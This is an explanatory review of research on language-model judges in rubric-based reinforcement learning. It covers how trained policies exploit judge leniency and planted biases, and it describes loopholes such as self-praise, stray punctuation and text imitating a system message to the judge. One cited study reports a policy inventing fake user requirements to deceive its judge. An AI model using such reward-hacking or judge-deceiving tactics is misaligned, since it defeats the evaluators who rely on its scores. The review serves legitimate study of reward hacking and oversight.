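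The method may add less when the judge already has a good rubric, because whoever wrote the rubric described success without seeing the answer. Yet rubric judges still give credit for vague answers, so a more specific description might help. For example, before seeing the warfarin answer, the judge could write that meeting criterion 3 requires a figure in grams per day. Andrade and colleagues tested the method only on agents and robots, so we don't know whether it helps judges that use rubrics.

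### A veto and a statistical correction

Jain and colleagues combined the verdicts of their 14 judges of programming feedback by majority vote and by minority veto, in which a comment fails if at least four judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and passed 95.5% of valid ones.

A veto is also less affected by missing verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the data, because it counts only the votes against a comment. But even rejecting a comment on a single vote against it would catch at most 74% of invalid comments, because every judge missed the other 26%, and could reject up to 42% of valid ones.

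The researchers chose the threshold of four to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The veto's largest error in these estimates was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. The veto does less well as a source of rewards. It gives good comments an advantage of 0.26 over bad ones, compared with 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which rejects more of both.

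The other method is a regression that estimates and corrects for each judge's error rates. If a share $g$ of a model's comments is valid, a judge passes a share

$$P = g\,(1-\text{false-reject rate}) + (1-g)\,(\text{false-accept rate}).$$

If the error rates are known, this gives

$$g = \frac{P-\text{false-accept rate}}{1-\text{false-accept rate}-\text{false-reject rate}}.$$

For example, if a judge with a false-accept rate of 75% and a false-reject rate of 4% passes 94.4% of a model's comments, the corrected estimate of the share that are valid is (0.944 − 0.75)/0.21, or about 92%.

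Jain and colleagues fitted all the rates at once, using the pass rates that 14 judges gave to 14 models, along with human labels for some of those models. With human labels for five models, the largest error in estimating a sixth was 1.2 points, compared with 15.8 points with no human labels. Each model wrote about 1,000 comments, and labelling the comments from five models took about 200 hours. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, but judges of agents missed more failures when the agent was stronger.

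Even a perfect correction to the average doesn't show which comments are invalid. Applying the formula to single verdicts turns a pass from 1 into (1 − 0.75)/0.21, or 1.19, and a fail from 0 into −0.75/0.21, or −3.57. Valid comments then average 1 and invalid ones average 0, but an invalid comment that the judge passed still gets 1.19, the same as a valid comment that passed. The correction stretches and shifts all the rewards without changing their order, so a policy that has found a loophole would still be rewarded for using it.

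### Compared with reversed and forced-choice questions

The experiments on reversed questions mostly measured contradictions, and none showed a judge catching more bad work. Forced choice has a mixed record.

With self-grounded verification, by contrast, the five judges in the table caught 9 to 25 percentage points more of the failed runs. The method targets leniency, which reversed questions do not affect. Like asking a question both ways, it needs one extra call, but that call is shorter because it leaves out most of the run.

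A judge could combine the two approaches by first describing what would meet a criterion, then checking the answer against the original and reversed wordings in separate calls. The description might stop it from giving credit when a dose is missing, while the reversed wording would offset a tendency to say yes. If an audit shows that the judge is lenient but hardly acquiescent, the developer can leave out the reversed question and save a call.

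## How does training find a judge's errors?

Training finds a judge's errors because it reinforces the answers that score higher than others to the same prompt. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change that comparison, though it can hide the difference between good and bad work. A policy can exploit only errors that favour some answers over others, and only if it already sometimes writes the favoured kind.

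### Scores compared within a group

Most of the training studies below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Within each group of answers to the same prompt, it turns every reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

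Suppose the policy writes four answers to the warfarin question, and none lists the signs of bleeding that criterion 4 requires. Answer C only hints at them by telling the patient to watch for anything unusual. The last three columns show each answer's advantage under three judges.

| Answer | Criteria met | Judge marks correctly | Judge passes criterion 4 for every answer | Judge passes criterion 4 only for C |
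|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.51 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| C (hints) | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.90 |
| D | 3 of 4 | +1.41 | +1.41 | +0.90 |

If the judge passes every answer on criterion 4, every reward rises by 0.25. The group's mean also rises by 0.25 and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages stay the same and the policy gains nothing from the judge's leniency. The policy also learns nothing about criterion 4, because an answer that did list the signs would get no extra credit.

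The judge's single mistake, passing criterion 4 only for C, gives C the same score as D, a better answer, and pushes B below average, although B should score the same as C. Over many groups, such mistakes teach the policy to hint.

The algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, and the policy can't choose its prompts. So the policy can't exploit a judge's being more generous on some prompts than on others. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, every advantage is zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the policy may still change a little even then, because many versions of the algorithm also pull it back towards its starting point.

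### Yes-saying at random

A real judge is unlikely to be so regular. It might say yes to a random share of bad answers without evaluating them and judge the rest properly. No kind of bad answer is then more likely to be approved than another, so the policy can't learn to produce the kind that gets approved.

Take the simplest case, in which the judge either passes or fails each answer. Let $J$ be the advantage of good work over bad, which is 1 minus the judge's two error rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the gap between the average advantage of a good answer and that of a bad one:

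$$\text{gap} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. If half the answers are bad and the judge makes no errors, $J$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the gap is 2. If the judge passes 40% of the bad answers at random, $J$ falls to 0.6, $\sigma$ is about 0.46 and the gap is 1.31. The policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

In the idealised model that Rad and colleagues analyse, bad answers eventually die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. They found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python programs and flipped some of its rewards at random. Real training runs are finite, though, so slower learning can produce a worse final policy. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with $J$ at 0.3, the policy's score in this study was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were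 false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Random errors did even less damage in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also used programming problems. With a false-reject rate of 5%, raising the false-accept rate from 5% to 50% lowered the policy's best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. With both rates at 50%, where the rewards carry no information, the best score was 0.781. Nearly all of these scores come from single runs, and because they are peaks, they would not show a later decline.

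Some naturally occurring errors are about as harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on programming problems whose tests were too weak to catch some wrong programs. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training. These false passes were concentrated in particular tasks, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. But the policies apparently found no general way to get wrong programs through weak tests.

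A policy can exploit a judge's tendency to say yes unless that tendency is equally strong for every answer. If the judge defaults to yes mainly when it is unsure, vague answers will get more undeserved yeses than answers that omit the point being judged, and the policy can learn to be vague.

### Errors that depend on the answer

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors tied to a feature of the answer. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can check every answer, and then built faults into the program. With random errors, the policies learned more slowly but ended up about as good as without errors. The same was true for some faults that rejected correct answers very often. When the program rejected every correct answer written in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese and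 then got better at arithmetic.

False accepts did lasting harm when they were tied to a feature of the answer. In one experiment, the program accepted any answer close to the right number. By about training step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, and the policy stopped improving.

In another experiment, the program accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and final accuracy depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers* reports 85.6% with a faultless program, 64.3% when the word was a polite opening, and 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language. The policy mostly kept reasoning correctly when it could put the polite opening in front, but with the programming language it began writing code it couldn't run and making up the output.

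To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that answers containing a given phrase would have earned from a faultless program. A positive average means the phrase tends to appear in good answers. Phrases that were common at the start made learning stall if they went with good answers and made performance collapse if they went with bad ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers usually faded away, because the policy was learning to avoid those answers. Rare phrases that went with good answers could spread as the policy learned to produce the correct work that appeared with them.

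The false-accept rate before training did not predict the damage well. When the program accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer false accepts at the start than when it accepted both. But the policy ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed it steadily in one direction.

Replacing the judge with a faultless program on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent stalling, but preventing a collapse required replacing it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the rewarded feature and combined it with correct work.

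### Which loophole comes first

A real judge has many faults, and a developer would like to know which one the policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using mathematics problems and language-model judges that compared each answer with the official one. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including stray punctuation, random characters, a bare claim to be correct, and text disguised as an instruction to the judge.

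The exposure of each kind of loophole answer, measured before training, is how often the policy wrote it times how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the exposure by 256, the number of answers the policy wrote in each training step, gives the number of rewarded answers of that kind to expect per step.

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, used any of the 14 kinds of loophole in only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers. Before the main training, the researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, most of them its own correct answers. Each kind of loophole made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that each kind appeared at all three levels.

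They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. They counted a loophole as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the loophole with the highest exposure. The loophole the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two.

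In six further runs, the fine-tuning examples contained only two kinds of loophole, chosen so that exposure favoured one and either the judge's acceptance or the policy's habits favoured the other. In all six, training first found the loophole that exposure favoured. The table shows three of these runs.

| Run | Loophole | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure per step | Exploited |
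|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims expert authority for being correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | First, at step 60 |
| 1 | Claims to be provable, with no proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | Stray punctuation | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | First, at step 40 |
| 2 | Opens a line of reasoning and stops | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Second, at step 50 |
| 3 | Claims to be provable, with no proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | First, at step 60 |
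| 3 | Imitates a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time it took to start. The researchers' fitted curve puts the start at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. A likely reason is that a habit needs a certain number of rewards to take hold. The loopholes that took hold had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers by the time exploitation began. No loophole with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

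Once most answers in a group use the first loophole, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that loophole. A second loophole can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the first and the policy still occasionally writes it. In all six runs where a second loophole spread, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

Closing one loophole doesn't achieve much if others are nearly as easy to find. The researchers repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the loophole the policy had exploited. Each time, the policy exploited a different one, only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

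A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers was not a useful guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had been fine-tuned from another to check answers. It was more accurate than the original on normal answers, 97.9% against 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. The policy never exploited the smallest judge, which was built to check answers and accepted almost none of the 14 kinds.

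### Why only hard prompts

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy could initially solve in one or two of eight attempts. It never occurred on easy ones, which the policy solved in five to seven. The advantage formula explains much of this. If the judge passes a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

(The 7 comes from this version of the algorithm dividing by 7 instead of 8 when calculating the standard deviation.) An accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.62 when the judge passes two of the eight answers, but only 0.72 when it passes five. Early in training, the advantage for an accepted loophole answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

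A loophole must also score above the group's average. On easy problems, the exploitable judges passed 61% to 67% of all answers, so a loophole they accepted 60% of the time would have scored below average. On hard problems, they passed only about 20%, so the same loophole would have scored well above average.

These experiments used one small policy, and the loopholes were common enough for the policy to find only because the researchers had planted them. Three comparison runs without planted loopholes showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The low starting frequency of exploits is less reassuring for rubrics, because a policy doesn't need special training to write an answer that names paracetamol and omits the dose.

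### A rubric judge during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked such errors during training on medical and science rubrics. They first compared seven candidate judges' verdicts on the untrained policy's answers with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The table shows five of the seven judges, with errors as shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine, wrongly passed | Medicine, wrongly failed | Science, wrongly passed | Science, wrongly failed |
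|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the available reward in medicine and 30% in science. If the policy met similar shares of the criteria, rough estimates of GPT-4o-mini's false-accept rate are 14% in medicine and 28% in science. For gpt-oss-120b, the estimates are about 6% and 8%.

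In each subject, Mahmoud and colleagues then trained one policy against GPT-4o-mini and another against gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

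The starting figure of 39% is much higher than GPT-4o-mini's error rate because it covers only new credits. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on an unmet criterion will sometimes credit it after failing it earlier, even if the policy hasn't changed. The share could also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements. But the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off, so total undeserved credit was also growing.

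Results on HealthBench, an outside test, are consistent with this. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per setting, but in medicine the share of new credits that were wrong rose by about 25 points at all three policy sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters).

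The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but both made the same three types of mistakes in nearly the same proportions: accepting part of a compound criterion, crediting something unstated, and matching too loosely. These proportions barely changed during training. To exploit the judge, the policy only had to write more of the kinds of answers that already fooled it.

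Every criterion in these data had a positive weight, so the experiment can't show how much of the undeserved credit came from acquiescence and how much from leniency.

About 90% of the weight was also on criteria that are met when something is present. That caused a problem that better judging did not solve, because a judge can apply such a rubric correctly and still reward a policy for padding its answers. Judges using the rubric preferred the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

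### Biases planted on purpose

With a real judge, it is hard to say which of its many biases a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding one known bias at a time. An ordinary judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and a second judge looked for a particular feature. The reward was

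$$r = s + 0.5\,b,$$

where $s$ is the ordinary score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Since the researchers recorded $s$ separately, they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus at the expense of quality.

They planted four preferences in each of two datasets, one medical and one of general instructions. The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited six of the eight.

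| Dataset | Feature rewarded | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm or polite closing | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A fixed structure | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Praise of its own answer | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Praise of its own answer | Step 478 | 0.53 |
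| Medical | A fixed structure | Never | |
| Instructions | Warm or polite closing | Never | |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Within each dataset, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner. This fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that a rewarded feature spreads more easily when it accompanies good work.

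Frequency probably mattered too, as the exposure results suggest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited the last two preferences because it rarely wrote that way on those tasks, and that it might have done so in a longer run. With only six cases, it is hard to separate the effect of frequency from that of the link with good work.

A larger bonus made exploitation start somewhat earlier. For particular words in medical answers, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. How fast a habit then spread depended more on how hard it was to produce. When simply asked to use the fixed structure, Qwen3-4B did so 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. In training, the share of answers with that structure took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, regardless of bonus size.

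The policy took longest to exploit the judge's preference for self-praise, and that preference did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. A developer who checked for exploitation only in the first 400 steps would have missed this case in both datasets.

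## Would balanced questions hold up under training?

Balanced questions would probably hold up only in part. They should remove the undeserved reward that comes from the judge's tendency to say yes, but not the reward that comes from its leniency, so training would then favour the answers that the judge overrates. This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a judge that uses reversed pairs of criteria or a balanced rubric.

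Developers have come closest to balanced questions by adding penalties. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method that adds a fixed set of criteria to penalize known failures, but these criteria aren't reversed versions of any others. Mahmoud and colleagues used only criteria with positive weights, and name negative criteria as a natural next step.

### How training would treat each fault

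The two faults have to vary from answer to answer, because a policy can exploit only differences between answers. Let answer $i$ truly meet a share $q_i$ of the criteria, and let leniency add $l_i$. Let yes-saying add $a_i$ to the judge's yes rate under the original wording and $a_i'$ under the reversed one. The balanced score is then

$$q_i + l_i + \frac{a_i - a_i'}{2}.$$

If the judge's tendency to say yes is equally strong under both wordings, the last term is zero for every answer, even if the tendency is much stronger for vague answers than for clear ones. If it adds 0.3 under the original wording but only 0.1 under the reversed one, the answer's final score is 0.1 too high, and the policy can learn to exploit that error.

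The table applies this to three invented answers, with equal yes-saying under both wordings.

| Answer | $q$ | $a$ | $l$ | Score, original wording only | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and hesitant | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Vague and confident | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Plain and more complete | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With only the original wording, both vague answers score higher than the better one. With balanced questions, the hesitant vague answer scores lowest, but the confident one ties with the better answer. Training would discourage hesitant vagueness but reward the confident kind, so the policy could still avoid the work.

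A simplified model of training shows why leniency tends to grow. Suppose each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to how far its reward lies above the average. The average leniency that the policy's answers receive then changes at a rate proportional to the covariance of leniency and reward, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. With balanced questions, that is

$$\text{Var}(l) + \text{Cov}(l, q).$$

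The variance is never negative, so leniency grows unless the answers that receive more of it are clearly worse than the rest. For acquiescence, the corresponding rate is $\text{Cov}(a, q) + \text{Cov}(a, l)$. Balancing removes the $\text{Var}(a)$ term, which would have made yes-saying reinforce itself. Answers that get more yes-saying can still become more common, but only if they are also better or receive more leniency.

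### A loophole that passes 60% of the time

Suppose the judge accepts a loophole answer 60% of the time on the original question. The developer adds the reversed question and gives credit only when both replies favour the answer. How much this helps depends on why the judge accepted the loophole answer.

If the cause is pure yes-saying, the judge also says yes to the reversed question, which counts against the answer, and the loophole never earns credit. If the judge instead makes an independent mistake on each question, and is wrong 60% of the time on both, the loophole passes the pair $0.6 \times 0.6$, or 36%, of the time. If both mistakes come from one favourable impression of the answer, it passes nearly 60% of the time. For mistakes with a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

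$$0.36 + 0.24\rho.$$

To estimate how this affects training, the table uses the curve fitted in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which relates exposure to when exploitation starts. The policy in the table writes the loophole in 2.5% of its 256 answers per step.

| Questions and cause of the mistakes | Loophole accepted | Exposure per step | Estimated start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 60% | 3.8 | Step 70 |
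| Both, independent mistakes | 36% | 2.3 | Step 120 |
| Both, correlation of 0.5 | 48% | 3.1 | Step 90 |
| Both, correlation of 0.9 | 58% | 3.7 | Step 75 |
| Both, pure yes-saying | 0% | 0 | Never |

The second question therefore delays exploitation by about 50 steps if the mistakes are independent, and by about 5 if they nearly always coincide. Even if they are independent, the second question gives little protection against the loopholes the judge accepts most often. A loophole that passes the original question 90% of the time would still pass both questions 81% of the time.

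These estimates could be wrong in either direction. In six later runs, exploitation began earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. On the other hand, a loophole spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. In one run, a loophole with a 30% acceptance rate never spread because the judge was already accepting 26% of all answers. Cutting a loophole's acceptance rate from 60% to 36% might therefore keep it from spreading at all on hard prompts. But the stricter rule also rejects some good answers, which lowers the average acceptance rate that the loophole has to exceed.

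How the developer combines the replies also matters. Averaging them would give this loophole an average reward of 0.6 whether the mistakes were independent or shared, so averaging would cause no delay. It would help only against yes-saying, where the loophole would get 0.3.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a judge gets a loophole answer wrong under both of two opposite wordings. The closest evidence compares different judges on the same wording. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev. Language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. If unrelated judges share mistakes this often, one judge probably repeats its own when it reads the same answer twice, although the change of wording may reduce the overlap.

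Training would also favour loopholes that fool the judge on both questions. Suppose the policy writes two loopholes equally often. The judge accepts the first 70% of the time on each question, and its mistakes on the two questions are independent. It accepts the second 55% of the time, because of a single favourable impression that affects both answers. With the original question only, the policy would exploit the 70% loophole first. With the pair, that loophole would pass 49% of the time and the second would still pass about 55%, so the policy would exploit the second first.

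### Loopholes that balancing could open

A judge that misreads reversed questions takes credit away from good answers. Suppose it always recognises a plainly stated dose when asked whether the answer gives one, but gets the reversed question wrong 30% of the time. The full answer then passes both questions 70% of the time. If a vague answer passes the original question 60% of the time and both questions nearly as often, adding the reversed question makes the reward worse, because it cuts the full answer's lead from 40 points to about 10.

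The policy could also learn to exploit the misreading. If judges, like the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, overlook a "not" more often when they are confident, the clearest answers will lose the most credit on negated criteria, and training will reward the policy for stating facts less plainly.

Penalties create a different incentive, which is to say little. With the 7-point credit and 5-point penalty of the flying-disc question, a policy that is right with probability $p$ gains on average from taking a position only when

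$$7p - 5(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 42\%.$$

A policy that is right less often than this earns more by staying noncommittal. That is reasonable if it would otherwise guess, but it could stop the policy from practising questions it might have learned to answer. An exact reversal avoids this problem, because an answer that gives no dose loses credit under both wordings.

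*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a doubt shared by judges turns into refusals in the trained model, and that using a jury of judges doesn't remove the problem. Training turns a judge's slight preference into a rule the policy follows. The paper also distinguishes exploits tied to one particular answer, which stay within the training questions, from those tied to a form of answer, which carry over to new questions. Vagueness and refusal are both forms of answer, so either can spread beyond the questions that first rewarded it.

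A rubric can also have balanced wording and still reward only additions. During training in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that required something to be present, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% among those that required the answer to be correct or to avoid something. Rewording half the presence criteria as "leaves out..." would balance the yeses and noes, but the policy would still gain by adding material and lose nothing by padding.

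Rewording also doesn't help when the rubric doesn't mention the fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a machine-written rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital. An answer with the right capital and another factual error gets full reward. Reversing the criterion wouldn't catch that error, because it would still check only the capital.

### Fixed or randomly drawn wordings

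A developer could pick one wording at random at each training step instead of asking both questions every time. Yang and colleagues tested a related idea, dropping whole criteria at random. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each step, they removed about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly graded the models' answers on separate benchmarks.

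In the run without dropping, the medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest policy. The last column is the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Score from stronger judge | Wrongly credited |
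|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | 30% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | 50% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria slowed the exploitation but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were missing, compared with 21.5 points when none were missing. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. They ran each setting only once, so the small differences in medicine are uncertain.

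Near-duplicate criteria weakened the effect of dropping criteria. If a requirement appears in $r$ criteria and each is dropped independently with probability $f$, the requirement disappears with probability $f^r$. With half the criteria dropped, a requirement that appears in two of them disappears only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half the time, and it improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

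Choosing at random between an original criterion and its reversal should offset yes-saying on average, because an answer would gain an extra $a$ at one step and lose $a$ at another. It would do nothing about leniency, because a lenient judge gives undeserved credit on both versions. The developer would need only one call per criterion instead of two, but could no longer require both replies to agree. All answers in a group would also have to be scored with the same wording of the criterion, as they were in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, or the algorithm would compare scores on different questions.

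A policy can learn to exploit the judge's reading of a particular phrase if that phrase never changes. Choosing randomly among several paraphrases of both the original and the reversed criterion would probably also make such exploits less reliable, though it wouldn't affect an answer that makes a good impression under every paraphrase.

The alternative is to change the criteria in response to what the policy does. *CARE* (2026) updates rubrics during training, rewriting a criterion that has a loophole or adding one for a new kind of exploit. This can address leniency, because the new criterion can describe the fault that the judge was overlooking. But the policy may soon find another loophole, so the developer has to keep revising the criteria.

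### Training on comparisons

Researchers have tested forced choice in training, at least in the form of comparing two answers, and the results conflict. The encouraging one comes from image generation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, had a model create eight images for each prompt and a judge compare them in pairs. Each image's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

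$$w_i = \frac{\text{comparisons won by image } i}{7}$$

For comparison, they trained the same image model on scores given to each image separately. With one scoring model, the images drifted towards oversaturated colours, and with another, towards an unnaturally dark style, while the scores kept rising. The policy trained on win rates showed neither fault. On a test of how well images matched their prompts, it scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best policy trained on separate scores and 61.3 before training. It also did best on three measures of image quality that were not used in training.

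*Pref-GRPO* attributes the difference to how the algorithm treats nearly equal scores. Dividing by a very small standard deviation turns tiny score differences into large advantages, so the policy optimizes for noise and small biases. But win rates don't make a small, consistent bias harmless. If a judge ranks eight images without contradictions, the winner always gets an advantage of 1.53, however narrowly it wins. Win rates do limit the effect of one outlier, which could otherwise get an advantage of up to 2.65. The pairwise judge was also a different model from those that gave separate scores, so some of the improvement may have come from better judging.

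The results for text are much worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained smaller judges to imitate a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' verdicts and checked the results with the reference judge. Two of the smaller judges compared answers in pairs. One gave its verdict immediately and agreed with the reference judge 90.0% of the time, while the other reasoned first and agreed 94.8% of the time.

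The policy trained against the judge that didn't reason severely exploited it. The policy trained against the reasoning judge got high scores even from the reference judge, but by giving deceptive answers. In some of them, it invented extra requirements, attributed them to the user and met them, which made the competing answer look incomplete. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training, tended to accept these requirements as genuine. On the harder part of a widely used benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, this small policy scored 86.2%, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

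A comparison gives the policy two ways to gain an undeserved win: making its own answer look better or making the other one look worse. Scoring each answer separately allows only the first. Liu and colleagues found the same general pattern with both methods, so comparing answers did not prevent exploitation. Comparisons also made training take about six times as long.

Later work has made comparisons fairer and reduced the number of calls they need, but these changes don't address leniency. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) either judges every pair of answers in both orders or compares one answer with each of the others in the group. For 16 answers judged in both orders, the single-opponent version takes 30 calls instead of 240.

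### Attackers that can read the criteria

A policy in training usually doesn't see the rubric and has to learn from its rewards what the judge accepts. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct attack. A model was given one criterion at a time and asked to write an answer that would score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge then scored the answer, and a separate model, given neither the score nor the attacker's strategy, classified whether it was an exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that both scored highly and were classified as exploits.

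Rewriting the criteria reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Another model proposed the changes after seeing examples of the judge's right and wrong verdicts. It could add a clause about what not to reward, cap the score when something was missing, split a criterion, or replace an abstract word with something the judge could observe. Roy and colleagues kept a change only if it lowered the fool rate without making the verdicts much less reliable. Agreement among judges fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement.

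If rewriting reduced the acceptance of a training loophole by the same proportion, exploitation would take about 1.3 times as long to start, compared with an estimated 1.7 times for a reversed pair with independent mistakes. But rewriting can also reduce leniency, because it changes what the judge looks for, and it needs no second call. For the warfarin rubric, the developer could add "Do not give credit if the answer names no figure in grams" before considering a reversed question.

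The attacks also show that consistent verdicts are not necessarily safe. Roy and colleagues compared six sources of rubrics, and the one with the highest agreement between judges was not the hardest to exploit. Similarly, a judge that rarely contradicts itself between original and reversed questions could still be exploitable. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains judges to give consistent verdicts across rules. Such training on reversed pairs might correct a judge that misreads negation, but it might also teach a lenient judge to be lenient on both versions of a question. The developer would then lose the contradictions that point to doubtful verdicts.

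### A second speaker instead of a second question

A judge answering a reversed question still sees only the policy's side, while debate adds an opponent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without the debate, and human judges 88%, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

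*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with one-sided advice, in which a single model tries to convince the judge. When the adviser was randomly assigned the right or wrong answer to argue for, judges did better with debate on every kind of task. Compared with asking the judge directly, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results on other tasks were mixed.

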